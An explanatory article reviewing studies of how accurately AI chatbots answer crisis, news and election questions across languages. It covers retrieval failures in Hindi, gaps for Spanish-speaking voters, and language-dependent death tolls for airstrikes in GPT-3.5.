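# How Reliably AI Chatbots Inform People About Crises in Different Languages

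## What does it mean for a chatbot to be less reliable in one language than in another?

An AI chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, which is trained on large amounts of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever a user types. Most chatbots accept questions in dozens of languages and reply in the language of the question. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites survey figures showing that 7% of news consumers worldwide, and 15% of those under 25, used a chatbot for news every week in 2025.

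Some people ask chatbots for crisis information while they are in a war, a flood, an epidemic or a refugee camp. The facts they need are usually recent and local, often disputed, and going to be acted on. A chatbot is less reliable in one language than in another if people who ask for the same facts get worse answers in one of the two. Researchers test this with parallel questions, which are the same questions asked in several languages, and compare the answers question by question. They call the drop in accuracy or quality a cross-lingual gap.

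### Stored knowledge and retrieval

A chatbot can get a fact in two ways. The first is to learn it before release, when developers train the model on web pages, books, encyclopedias and other text, called the training data. The model can then answer many questions from this stored knowledge, without looking anything up. Researchers call it "parametric knowledge" because it is held in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

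A model's training data end at a date called the knowledge cutoff. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (da Silva and Eicher, 2026) points out that this date is only a rough guide to what the model knows. A document from before the cutoff may be missing from the training data, and the model may fail to reproduce one that is included.

The model's training data does not contain reports of yesterday's flood, so the chatbot needs retrieval to answer questions about it. The chatbot turns the question into search queries, a search engine or document collection returns pages, and the model writes an answer from the passages it selects. Each step can fail separately. The query may be in a language that nobody used to report the flood, the search engine may rank an old page first, or the model may pick a page about a different flood.

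A test by Suzgun and colleagues shows how much depends on retrieval. They asked six commercial chatbots about news that the BBC had published the same day, in six languages. The models got 51–61% of the multiple-choice questions right without web search and 89–97% with it. Blind guessing among the five options would give 20%, so background knowledge and elimination still help, but they would help much less with an open-ended question about a particular bridge. Most of the errors also arose in retrieval.

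### Languages with much text and languages with little

Both routes depend on text that people have written and put online, and some languages have vastly more of it than others. A high-resource language has plenty of digital text and data for building AI systems, while a low-resource language has little. Most researchers start from the classification in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), which sorts almost 2,500 languages into six classes by how much unlabelled text and how many labelled datasets they have. The paper measures unlabelled text by counting Wikipedia pages, and labelled datasets (text that people have annotated for some task) by counting entries in two large catalogues.

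| Class | What the languages have | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, "Left-Behinds" | Virtually no text or datasets | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1, "Scraping-Bys" | Some text, almost no labelled data | Bhojpuri, Cherokee | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2, "Hopefuls" | A small set of labelled data | Amharic, Swahili, Zulu | 19 | 300 million |
| 3, "Rising Stars" | A strong web presence, too little labelled data | Ukrainian, Bengali, Indonesian | 28 | 1.1 billion |
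| 4, "Underdogs" | Text on the scale of class 5, less labelled data | Russian, Korean, Dutch | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5, "Winners" | Abundant text and labelled data | English, Spanish, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

The classes do not follow the number of speakers. Joshi and colleagues open by comparing Dutch, which had roughly 29 million native speakers and 2 million Wikipedia articles, with Somali, which had roughly 18 million native speakers and 5,500 articles. By December 2026 the Somali edition had grown to about 14,000 articles, still less than one for every 150 in Dutch.

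The same mismatch appears in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the text for training. According to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026), English accounts for 42.1% of its pages and 18.5% of the world's speakers, while Arabic accounts for 0.7% of the pages and 4.1% of the speakers. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) groups Urdu, Burmese and Swahili among the languages that each make up less than 0.1% of the archive. *M-GATE* (2026) puts the share for Assamese, which has 23.6 million speakers, at 0.004%, but warns that language-detection software probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts.

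Any such ranking depends on what is counted, and Wikipedia is an especially unreliable measure. The edition in Waray, a language of the Philippines with some 3.6 million speakers, has over 1.2 million articles, but bots wrote most of them and only about 80 people actively edit it. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) therefore proposes redoing the 2020 classes by the size of each language's web text. In *BYOL* (2026), Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues take a similar approach. They argue that the 2020 classes predate modern language models, and they set up four tiers by the number of words in a cleaned web collection, from under 5 million ("extreme-low") to over 100 billion ("high"). The amount of web text doesn't always match the number of speakers either. Icelandic has a strong web presence, while Saraiki has very little despite its millions of speakers.

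There is no agreed definition of a "low-resource" language. Nigatu and colleagues (2024), in *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, read 150 papers that use the term and found that some meant a shortage of data, while others meant a lack of software tools, trained specialists or money. The term is best read as a rough label for languages with little available text and data, which can include languages with many speakers.

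### The question, the place and the sources

When a chatbot does worse in Hindi than in English, the cause could be the prompt language (the language the user asks in), the region the question concerns, or the language of the sources behind the answer. These often go together, since people who ask in Hindi are mostly asking about India. Suzgun and colleagues took their Hindi questions from the BBC's Hindi service and acknowledge that they use "region" and "language" somewhat interchangeably. In a crisis, the three often don't match. A refugee in Warsaw may ask in Ukrainian about rules published only in Polish, and an aid worker may ask in English about a district where all the reporting is in Burmese.

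Suppose rivers flood on the same day in Minneapolis, an American city with extensive news coverage and many Somali speakers, and in a small town on the Shabelle river in Somalia. In each place, people ask a chatbot in English and in Somali which bridge is open.

| | About Minneapolis | About the town on the Shabelle |
|---|---|---|
| Asked in English | The city and local stations post closures in English. Search finds them, and the answer is probably right and recent. | English pages offer an aid agency's summary from yesterday, or a report on an earlier flood. The answer may sound sure and name the wrong bridge. |
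| Asked in Somali | The facts are online, but in English. The answer depends on whether the search crosses into English and whether the model carries names and times back correctly. | The best reports are in Somali, but many are on the radio or in voice messages. If someone has posted them as text, this could be the best way to ask. If not, there is little to find. |

Each column covers one place across several prompt languages, and each row covers one prompt language across several places. The language of the sources also varies from cell to cell and explains much of the results, though it has no axis of its own.

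The bottom right cell may also contain a data void, a topic on which a language has so few credible sources that poor ones dominate the search results. State media may fill this gap. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) notes that they are a prominent source for low-resource languages, both in training data and in the pages available for retrieval.

*NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) reports real measurements for a table like this one, though they cover official statistics, not floods. Native speakers of Nigerian languages wrote 100 questions on population and health, which the researchers used to test the stored knowledge of eight models. They asked the questions about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, in five languages. In English, the models averaged 49–50% on the two Western countries and 20% on Nigeria. In Yorùbá, they averaged about 27% on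 the Western countries and 11% on Nigeria.

In English, the models scored 30 points lower on the Nigerian questions than on questions about the two countries where they did well, and switching to Yorùbá lowered the Nigerian score by another 9 points. The switch lowered scores for the other two countries by more, 22 to 24 points, presumably because those scores had further to fall. Letting the models answer the Yorùbá questions in English raised the Nigerian score by only 1.9 points, so for most of these facts the difficulty was not in putting the answer into Yorùbá. The benchmark is narrow, however, with 81 Nigerian items drawn from a single survey report. The grading was also done by one LLM judge (a language model that marks other models' answers), and no human graders checked it.

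The better language for a question seems to depend on the model and the kind of fact, so English is not always the safer choice. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, mostly from local exams and licensing tests, and on English translations of those questions. GPT-5.5 scored 77.5% in the original languages and 71.3% in English. The gap was larger for knowledge recorded mainly in local sources, at 72.5% against 63.4%. Its lower scores in English may partly be due to the translations, which GPT-5.5 itself produced and which could blur local terms. Most of the open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did better in English.

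The language of a chatbot's sources can affect its answers even when the language of the answers stays the same. da Silva and Eicher gave five models the same articles in 18 languages, changing only the language of the articles. The models always answered in English, and each answer was scored by how much its wording overlapped with a reference answer. On the more demanding questions, the score was 0.456 for articles in English and, on average, 0.078 lower for articles in the less-resourced languages. The loss tended to be larger in the lower Joshi classes, but it was smaller for Swahili than for Portuguese, so a language's class does not fully determine how well a model will read it.

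In that experiment the model always received the right page, but in ordinary use its search may return a different one. Suzgun and colleagues describe a question in Hindi about what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC Hindi article gave 7%, English-language maritime pages gave 10–12%, and the models answered from the English pages.

### Five ways an answer can fail

Most of these tests mark an answer right or wrong. That is too coarse for someone relying on the answer in a crisis, where at least five kinds of failure are worth telling apart.

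An answer is wrong if it names a closed bridge, confuses two bridges, or invents one. Users sometimes contribute to these errors by including a false premise (a mistaken assumption) in the question. For example, someone who has heard a rumour might ask how to get across "now that the old bridge has collapsed", and the chatbot might suggest a long detour even though the old bridge is standing.

An outdated answer is one that used to be true. For example, a chatbot might say a bridge is open because a web page still lists it as open, as it was at six in the morning, even though it flooded at nine. Tests of news accuracy may miss many of these errors. In the error analysis by Suzgun and colleagues, confused timeframes and outdated facts together made up 1.8% of the mistakes, but the questions stated the date and asked about details fixed in a published article, whereas road conditions can change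 within hours.

Afolabi and colleagues count a chatbot's refusal to answer as incorrect, which is reasonable for a test of knowledge. In a flood, however, a wrong answer can be more dangerous than a refusal, because a person may set off based on the wrong answer, while someone who gets no answer will probably ask someone else.

Hedging is wording that weakens or avoids a claim. It is a fault only if the evidence supports a firmer claim. "Reports conflict about the north bridge" is a good answer if reports do conflict. But if the road authority closed the bridge an hour ago and nobody disputes it, the answer "conditions may vary" leaves out what the user needs to know.

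Finally, an answer can be correct but unusable where the person is. A chatbot might say that a bridge is open when only vehicles with a military permit can cross it. It might recommend a county road map to someone in Somalia, where there is no equivalent, or give an emergency number that works in another country. Such answers are more likely in languages spoken in many countries. Romanou and colleagues distinguish questions whose correct answer depends on the country, such as those about prescription rules and civil procedures, and note that for Spanish, Arabic or French, the language alone does not determine which answer is right. An Arabic speaker who asks whether a pharmacy will sell an antibiotic without a prescription could get an accurate account of another country's law.

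### Why crisis information is a hard case

Facts in a crisis change by the hour, so a chatbot's stored knowledge is of little use and even a good search result is soon out of date. Early reports are also incomplete. A chatbot that searches at ten o'clock may find a first estimate, and the correction may appear at noon on a different page.

The first reports tend to be in the local language and come from a local radio station, a municipal office or a neighbour's post. International coverage in English comes later and leaves out the bridge. Search handles this kind of detail worst. Suzgun and colleagues found that complete retrieval failures were concentrated among very local details, and that in Hindi they often involved village-level incidents. Their material came from the BBC, which search engines index well, and they expect worse results with less prominent outlets.

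In wars, and sometimes in epidemics, the parties also dispute the facts. Each side may have its own account of who shelled a road or whether a corridor is safe, and these accounts may circulate in different languages. A chatbot that retrieves pages in only one language can then repeat one side's account without indicating that another exists. Searching further in that language may only turn up more pages with the same account.

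People in a crisis also act before they can check a chatbot's answer. Checking takes a working connection, a charged phone, time and a second source, and a flood or nearby fighting tends to take away several of these at once. Someone who asks in English about Minneapolis can usually compare the answer with the city's website, but a Somali speaker living along the Shabelle River may have only the chatbot's answer and what the neighbours have heard.

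## How accurate are chatbots on breaking news in different languages?

The BBC-based test by Suzgun and colleagues is one of the most detailed on same-day news. Every day for 14 days in February 2026, they took the top 15 articles from each of six BBC services: US & Canada (in English), Afrique (French), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Local journalists write these articles in their own languages rather than translating them from an English feed. Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, turned each service's articles into 25 five-option multiple-choice questions a day. Six chatbots answered all 2,100 questions with web search switched on.

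The questions asked for details that a reader of the article would know. One in Arabic asked how many Islamic State detainees had gone from Syria to Iraq, and one in Hindi asked when and where a Lamborghini crashed in the city of Kanpur. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Chatbot | English | French | Arabic | Russian | Turkish | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.6 | 94.9 | 97.7 | 98.0 | 96.3 | 90.0 |
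| Grok 4 | 96.9 | 96.0 | 97.7 | 98.0 | 95.7 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.0 | 94.3 | 90.9 | 97.4 | 95.7 | 88.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 95.7 | 90.6 | 91.1 | 90.6 | 92.6 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5 | 88.6 | 85.7 | 87.4 | 86.9 | 85.7 | 75.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 74.3 | 72.0 | 70.6 | 68.3 | 74.3 | 54.6 |
| Average | 91.3 | 88.9 | 89.2 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 79.3 |

Every chatbot did worst in Hindi. The gap remains even without GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, puts the error rate of the other five at about 16% in Hindi and 5–8% in the other languages.

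Chatbots scored only 1.3 to 2.4 points lower in French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish than in English. Each service supplied 350 questions, so differences that small could be due to chance in which questions were included. Chatbots therefore don't seem to be generally less accurate outside English, at least in languages with this much text online.

The choice of chatbot mattered about as much as the language. Gemini 3 Flash was more accurate in Hindi than GPT-5 was in English, though Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions, which may have helped it slightly. Stronger chatbots also tended to lose less accuracy when the language changed. Gemini 3 Flash was 6.6 points less accurate in Hindi than in English, while GPT-4o mini was 19.7 points less accurate.

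The questions differed between languages, however, because each service's questions came from its own articles. BBC Hindi carries more local, transport and education stories than the other services, and chatbots do worse on those topics in every language. The 12-point gap between English and Hindi therefore overstates the effect of language. When Suzgun and colleagues compared questions on the same topic, the gap was smaller but remained. In education, for example, chatbots were still less accurate on questions from BBC Hindi than on those from the other five services. They conclude that topic mix contributes to the gap, but that language and web indexing explain more of it.

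### From a Hindi question to an English source

The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi and reasoned competently in it. What they often failed to do was find the Hindi article. The question about Indian merchant sailors, mentioned earlier, shows step by step how a different figure can get into a fluent answer:

1. A user asks in Hindi what percentage of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. That day's BBC Hindi article gives 7%.
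2. The chatbot searches the web, and English-language pages about shipping come up ahead of the Hindi article.
3. The English pages give 10–12%, a figure with a different scope and date.
4. The model reads those pages correctly and answers from them in Hindi. GPT-5 answered 10% in a single sentence and linked to Sagar Sandesh, an English-language shipping portal.
5. The user sees a confident answer with a link, and no sign that Hindi reporting gives another number.

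Nobody outside the companies can observe the second step directly, so Suzgun and colleagues infer it from the links in the answers. They list several possible causes: more English coverage of the event, a search engine that ranks English pages higher, or a model that phrases its searches in a way that favours those pages.

It is also debatable whether 10% is an error. The question did not mention the BBC, and the trade press may have had good grounds for its figure. Suzgun and colleagues call such answers "smart wrong" because they match the source the model consulted. Some of the Hindi gap may therefore reflect disagreement between sources rather than false answers.

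GPT-5 wrongly answered a question in Arabic about evacuations during floods in Morocco. BBC Arabic reported that the authorities had evacuated about 180,000 people from the city of Ksar el-Kebir, some 70% of its population. GPT-5 wrote that the number was 50,000, citing a Ukrainian news site and another site called Maghrebi, and then selected the option "10,000". The 50,000 figure was probably an early count that was out of date, and an aid worker who planned shelter around it would have been about 130,000 places short.

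### What caused the errors

Suzgun and colleagues had three language models classify all 1,497 wrong answers by cause and used the majority classification. All three models gave the same cause for only 54.5% of the answers, so the share of errors attributed to each cause is approximate.

| What went wrong | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Retrieval failure: the search found nothing relevant enough | 38.8% |
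| Source divergence: the search found a source on the topic with different details | 32.7% |
| The model had the right information but gave its answer in a form that could not be scored | 9.2% |
| The model overrode its sources with its own reasoning | 8.2% |
| The model attached a fact to the wrong person, place or organisation | 4.5% |
| The model misread the right source | 3.3% |
| The model confused dates or gave outdated facts | 1.8% |
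| The model dropped a qualifier, such as "proposed" | 1.5% |

The top two rows add up to 71.5%, while misreading the right source was rare. Outdated facts probably cause more errors than the 1.8% attributed to them. Suzgun and colleagues point out that many confused dates are counted in the source-divergence row, and the evacuation figure might also belong there.

The clearest evidence that the Hindi gap arises in retrieval comes from tests with search turned off. Without search, GPT-5's accuracy fell 31 points in English, to about 58%, but only 15 points in Hindi, to about 60%. So GPT-5 was about as accurate in Hindi as in English when it had to rely on stored knowledge and eliminating wrong answers, but 13 points more accurate in English when it could search. The comparison isn't perfect, since the Hindi questions may have been easier to guess, but if weakness in Hindi itself caused the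 gap, GPT-5 should have scored lower in Hindi without search too.

Grok 4 linked to BBC News about twice a day in Hindi, compared with about eight or nine times a day in each of the other five languages.

English sources only partly explain the lower accuracy in Hindi. Nine of the ten websites that the chatbots cited most across all six services were mainly in English, and English Wikipedia came first. For Hindi questions, it supplied 3.1% of the links, while Aaj Tak, the leading Hindi-language outlet, supplied 2.2%. But the chatbots favoured English sources at least as clearly for Russian questions, where English Wikipedia and the *Guardian* together supplied 5.4% of the links and the leading Russian outlet 2.2%, and accuracy in Russian was still 89.9%. Source divergence also made up about the same share of errors in French (39.5%) as in Hindi (38.5%), although Hindi had almost twice as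 many errors overall.

Using an English source presumably does little harm when it has the same facts as the local report, which is more likely for a story about peace talks than for one about a village in northern India. The trouble in Hindi may be that more of the questions were about local stories, and the Hindi pages that could have answered them were harder to find.

All the queries came from servers in the United States, which may have made the chatbots' answers worse. Search engines adjust their results to the user's location, so someone asking in Hindi from Lucknow might get more Hindi pages.

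### Open-ended questions and false premises

On 6 April 2026, Suzgun and colleagues gave the chatbots one day's questions both with five answer options and without any, as people in a crisis would ask them. Accuracy fell from 86.9% with the options to 70–71% without them. It fell by 11 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro and 22 for GPT-4o mini. Three LLM judges marked the open answers, and all three agreed on 94.7% of them.

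The chatbots kept the same ranking when the answer options were removed, but their scores may not stay roughly equal across languages. GPT-5's score in Arabic fell by 32 percentage points. That is eight questions out of 25, too few to conclude much about Arabic, but it is a reason not to assume that chatbots would answer open questions equally well in the five languages where their multiple-choice scores were similar.

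The researchers also tested questions with false premises. Over four days, they altered one detail in each of 100 English questions and added a sixth option for rejecting the question. One question asked how a sheriff had described the six survivors of an avalanche near Lake Tahoe. The BBC article described the nine people who died, and one option repeated that description.

The four chatbots in this test scored 88–96% on ordinary questions. On questions altered to include a false detail, Grok 4 scored 70%, Gemini 3 Pro 55% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 46%, while GPT-5 scored 19%, barely above the 17% expected from guessing. Spotting the false detail and answering correctly despite it were partly separate skills. Claude 4.5 Sonnet flagged 78% of the false details but often still chose a wrong option. Grok 4 flagged only 59% but scored highest because its search often found the correct facts anyway.

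When a chatbot flags a mistake, it helps someone acting on a rumour even if the rest of its answer is wrong, because it warns them to check. GPT-5 gave that warning only 36% of the time. Suzgun and colleagues ran this test only in English and wrote the traps deliberately, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen in everyday use or whether they are more common in Hindi.

### The broadcasters' study

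The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, the BBC and 21 other broadcasters tested how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered news questions in 14 languages. According to EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. The headline of the press release, EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), includes the phrase "regardless of language or territory", which seems at first to contradict the Hindi result.

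The broadcasters put the same 30 questions to the free versions of the four chatbots in May and June 2025, translating them where necessary. They asked each chatbot to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sources, context and the separation of fact from opinion. The most common problem was with sources, where 31% of answers had significant faults such as missing links or links that did not support the claim. Accuracy was a significant problem in 20% of answers, and missing context in 14%.

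The EBU and BBC say they did not design their research to compare countries or languages, and the report's claims about languages are more cautious than the headline's. Across 23 sets of answers, one for each broadcaster and language, the share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% to 67%, and the share with a significant accuracy problem ranged from 8% to 40%.

Each set had only about 120 answers, so chance could shift a result by roughly nine points either way. The range of results is too wide to be explained by chance alone, but language may not be the reason for it. Each broadcaster's journalists marked their own set of answers, and some may have been stricter than others. Some broadcasters' pages are also easier for a search engine to find. "Regardless of language" is accurate in the sense that every broadcaster found many problems, but the study did not show that problems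 were equally common in every language.

The 14 languages did not include Hindi, and all but Georgian are official languages somewhere in the European Union, Norway, Ukraine or the United Kingdom. An average across them therefore could not have shown the gap that Suzgun and colleagues found.

The two studies also asked different kinds of questions. The broadcasters chose stories of worldwide interest, such as President Trump's tariffs and the election of a pope, and preferred questions that most of them had covered. A chatbot could find good material on these stories in any of the 14 languages, and an English source would usually have the same facts. Suzgun and colleagues asked for single details from that day's articles, and other sources are more likely to differ on those.

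The studies differed even more in how they marked answers. Suzgun and colleagues counted an answer with the right fact and a broken link as correct, while the broadcasters could count it as having a significant problem. This matters a lot for Gemini's ranking. Gemini did worst by far in the broadcasters' study, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sources, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three chatbots. Eight months later, newer versions of Gemini took two of the top three places in the BBC-based test, where links did not affect the score.

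The broadcasters' question closest to a crisis was how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake of March 2025. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of the answers had a significant problem, compared with 9% for the question of how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup. Several chatbots repeated an early estimate from the United States Geological Survey of 10,000 to 100,000 deaths. The Spanish broadcaster RTVE noted that the survey's model had given that range a 35% probability. Without the probability, a reader could easily mistake a forecast made just after the earthquake for a reported death toll.

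The broadcasters found that answers in English were more likely to include at least one link than answers across the full set of languages. A person who asks in another language may therefore find it harder to check the answer, even if it is just as good.

### Differences between countries

Some of the apparent gap between languages may come from which country a question is about. *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics* (Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues, 2026) compared eight free chatbots on 30 topics in 15 countries. The topics were long-running political and social issues, such as elections in Egypt and the conflict in West Papua, rather than breaking news. For each topic, specialists wrote a short reference text, and other experts scored the chatbots' paragraphs from 1 to 5 on neutrality, factual accuracy, balance and tone.

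Average scores were above 4.1 for the United Kingdom, Spain, Brazil, Canada and Egypt, and at or just below 3.9 for Indonesia, Argentina and Mexico. On factual accuracy alone, Brazil and Egypt scored highest at 4.38, while Mexico, Romania and Colombia scored between 3.75 and 3.81.

The experts prompted the chatbots in English and in local languages, but Dragomir and colleagues pooled the results, so their scores cannot show whether asking in Hindi or Indonesian gave a worse answer than asking in English. The scores do suggest that language is not the only factor, since Spain scored well but Mexico and Argentina did not, even though all three share Spanish as the local language.

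Even that comparison is imprecise. The topics for Spain were hate crimes and political corruption, while those for Mexico were judicial reform and sexual diversity, and different experts may have marked more or less generously. Either factor could explain a difference of half a point on a five-point scale.

The experts' notes on what the chatbots left out are more informative than the scores. Several chatbots described police raids, online entrapment and forced medical examinations when asked about the persecution of LGBTQ+ people in Egypt, which human-rights groups have documented for decades. On West Papua, the chatbots tended to mention "long-standing tensions" but omit many of the alleged abuses by security forces that local and specialist outlets have reported. On Romanian hospitals, they covered staff shortages and low spending but mostly omitted the fires and infection scandals that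 dominate the news there.

Someone deciding whether to travel through West Papua or enter a Romanian hospital would get an accurate outline but not the information that matters to their decision. A test that marks single facts as right or wrong would not detect this omission.

### The same questions in English and Spanish

To isolate the effect of the prompt language, researchers need to keep the place and the question the same. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, did this before the United States midterm elections of November 2026. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), it asked six chatbots 15 practical questions about voting in each of ten states, in both English and Spanish, and collected 900 answers in each language.

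The election questions have much in common with crisis questions. The rules are local, several had changed recently, and a voter who follows a wrong answer may lose the chance to vote. The researchers first wrote a complete answer to each question from official sources. Seven analysts, with help from a language model, then checked whether the chatbot's answer was correct, current and complete enough to act on.

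In English, 71% of the answers passed, compared with 55% in Spanish. Every chatbot did worse in Spanish. GPT-5.5 fell from 89% to 82%, Grok 4.3 fell 10 points, Sonnet 4.6 fell 14, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark each fell more than 20. Most of these models are newer than the ones in the BBC-based test, so the gap between languages persists in newer models. Before the 2024 presidential election, Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish* had already reported that most of the models in an earlier test did worse in Spanish.

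About 64% of the drop came from answers that were correct on the main point but incomplete or unclear. An answer might leave out a deadline, or not mention that a voter without identification can cast a provisional ballot, which officials count once they confirm the voter's eligibility. Outdated or wrong answers also rose from 12% to 18%.

One of the largest gaps between English and Spanish was on the simplest question, "Can I vote by mail?" When the researchers asked it for each state, only 42% of the Spanish answers were complete, 35 points lower than in English, even though the Spanish answers were not shorter. Some of them used literal translations that blurred the difference between a polling place and a county election office, which could send a voter to the wrong building.

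This 16-point gap is larger than the gap between English and Hindi in the BBC-based test, even though Spanish is among the languages with the most text online. One reason is that the marking is stricter. A chatbot that can pick the right figure from five options can still leave out a deadline when it has to write the whole answer.

The other likely reason is the language of the sources. In the BBC-based test, questions in French were about stories that journalists had reported in French. But a question in Spanish about Ohio's voter registration concerns rules that officials write and debate mainly in English, so the model has to translate every condition and exception. The Somali speaker in Minneapolis faces the same problem when asking about closures that the city posts in English. Minnesota had the widest gap of the ten states, with 77% of English answers passing and 50% of Spanish ones.

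The chatbots relied on similar kinds of sources in both languages. Government websites supplied 60% of all the links. But some answers had no links, probably because the model had not searched. Only a third of these answers were complete, and fewer than one in ten of the Spanish ones were. Some details may therefore be missing because the model did not search, rather than because it found the wrong page.

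The gap between languages nearly disappeared when de la Fuente and colleagues asked chatbots about well-known false claims of election fraud. The chatbots rejected the claims in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones. Fact-checkers have covered these claims at length, and rejecting one takes less detail than explaining how to register to vote.

The exact numbers are uncertain. The researchers asked each question only once, and a chatbot can answer differently on a second try. They chose states where the rules were changing or in dispute, so accuracy across the whole country is probably higher. They also tested five of the six chatbots through developer interfaces, which can behave differently from the public apps. None of these limitations should favour English in particular, and the drop appeared in all six chatbots, so the drop is fairly certain even if its exact size of 16 points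 is not.

### Languages outside these tests

None of these studies includes Amharic, Hausa, Burmese or Pashto, which are all spoken in places with recent wars and large displaced populations. The BBC-based test also includes no low-resource languages. Joshi and colleagues put Hindi in their second-highest resource class, alongside Russian and Turkish.

The Hindi result is hard to extend to other languages. Hindi fell 10 points behind comparable languages despite having so much text, so languages with far fewer news sites to search could fall further. Suzgun and colleagues expect the problem to affect other languages that search engines index poorly. But resource class, which groups languages by how much text they have, did not predict the gap in their test, since Russian and Turkish showed almost none. A guess for Amharic or Pashto based on the amount of text alone could be well off.

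The BBC is also an unusual source because it is prominent in search results yet restricts automated copying of its articles. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and the two OpenAI models almost never linked to it, so they had to find the same facts elsewhere. Other outlets usually carry the facts in a BBC story. But a district radio station in northern Nigeria may be the only source for what it reports, so a chatbot that misses its page may not find the information at all.

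Of the languages in these studies, Ukrainian and Georgian come closest to the missing ones, since speakers of both have lived through recent wars. The broadcasters' study included about 120 answers in each, too few for a firm comparison with English. The Georgian broadcaster GPB reported that when it asked the chatbots to use its website, few did so consistently, and most relied on English-language summaries instead.

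## Does a chatbot describe the same war differently in different languages?

A chatbot may describe the same war differently to speakers of each side's language, because the two sides often publish different accounts in different languages. Researchers have found such differences in answers about airstrikes on Palestinians and Kurds, Russia's war in Ukraine, and Chinese claims about Taiwan and the West. The largest gaps were in models that are now several generations old.

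A chatbot's answers can differ between languages without any of them being false. Suppose people ask about the same airstrike in two languages. If the strike took place and one answer denies it, that answer is false. If one answer mentions the children who died and the other mentions a weapons store next door, both may be true, but they give readers different impressions of the strike. If the hospital counts forty dead, the army admits to twelve and no independent observer has reached the site, the death toll is in dispute, and a good answer gives both figures in both languages. The tests below measured different combinations of false claims, selective emphasis and the handling of disputed facts.

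### Deaths in Israeli and Turkish airstrikes

Kazenwadel and Steinert (2023), in *How User Language Affects Conflict Fatality Estimates in ChatGPT*, asked GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, how many people had died in ten Israeli strikes on Palestinians and ten Turkish strikes on Kurds. They asked about the Israeli strikes in Hebrew and Arabic, and about the Turkish strikes in Turkish and Kurmanji, the main form of Kurdish in south-eastern Turkey and northern Iraq. On average, the model's death tolls were 27% lower in the attacker's language.

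For the journal version, which has the same title, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) increased the sample to 50 strikes from each conflict, drawn at random from a dataset of individual violent events compiled largely from international news. Each question named the attacker, the date and the place. GPT-3.5 translated the question, then answered it 50 times in new sessions that used only the language of the translation. It then translated the answers into English, and the researchers coded them by hand. Native speakers checked a sample for translation errors.

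The larger test gave a similar result. Death tolls in the answers were 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish. These percentages are relative to the average of the two languages, so if the average were 100 deaths, a 34% gap would mean 83 deaths in the Hebrew answer and 117 in the Arabic one. The standard errors were 11 and 12 percentage points. A standard error is the typical amount by which chance shifts a result, and a gap of less than two standard errors could easily be due to chance.

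The amount of text in each language probably doesn't explain the gap. Turkish has several times as many speakers as Kurmanji, and Hebrew has far fewer than Arabic, but in both conflicts the chatbot gave lower tolls in the attacker's language.

In the 2023 version, which collected 100 answers in each language, GPT-3.5 denied knowing of the strike or described a different event in 29 Hebrew and 38 Turkish answers, compared with five in Arabic and none in Kurdish. Asked in Turkish about Turkish strikes on Kurds, it often described instead the deaths of 13 Turkish captives executed in a cave in 2021 by the PKK, a Kurdish militant group. When Steinert and Kazenwadel counted such answers as zero deaths, the gap between languages grew to more than 50%.

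All the strikes were real, so these are false denials. The experiment doesn't show whether GPT-3.5 would also invent deaths for a strike that never happened, or whether it would do so more often in one language.

On average, GPT-3.5's death tolls were far too high in both languages, so its lower Hebrew tolls were closer to the dataset than its Arabic ones. Steinert and Kazenwadel also searched a news archive for Arabic reports from the day of each Israeli strike and the three days after it. The tolls in those reports matched the dataset on average.

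Their explanation is that GPT-3.5 had not learned which death toll belonged to which strike, so it used numbers that often appear near similar words, such as the toll of a more famous attack or the running total for a whole war. Those numbers tend to be large, and deadly attacks on a group presumably get more coverage in that group's own language.

The denials seem to have a different cause. For the 50 Turkish strikes, the researchers found only one Turkish news report with a death toll, and it listed one death where the dataset lists five. The model may have denied a strike or answered about another event because it had so little to learn from. The archive covered neither Hebrew nor Kurdish, so the researchers could not run the same check for the other language in each pair.

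The answers also differed in which facts they included. When the researchers asked more generally what had happened in each Israeli strike, GPT-3.5 mentioned civilian casualties more than twice as often in Arabic as in Hebrew, and dead children six times as often. It used the word "terrorist" more than six times as often in Hebrew as in Arabic. In the Turkish–Kurdish comparison, it mentioned dead children ten times as often in Kurdish as in Turkish. These figures count every mention, true or not, but answers could differ in this way even if every sentence in them were true.

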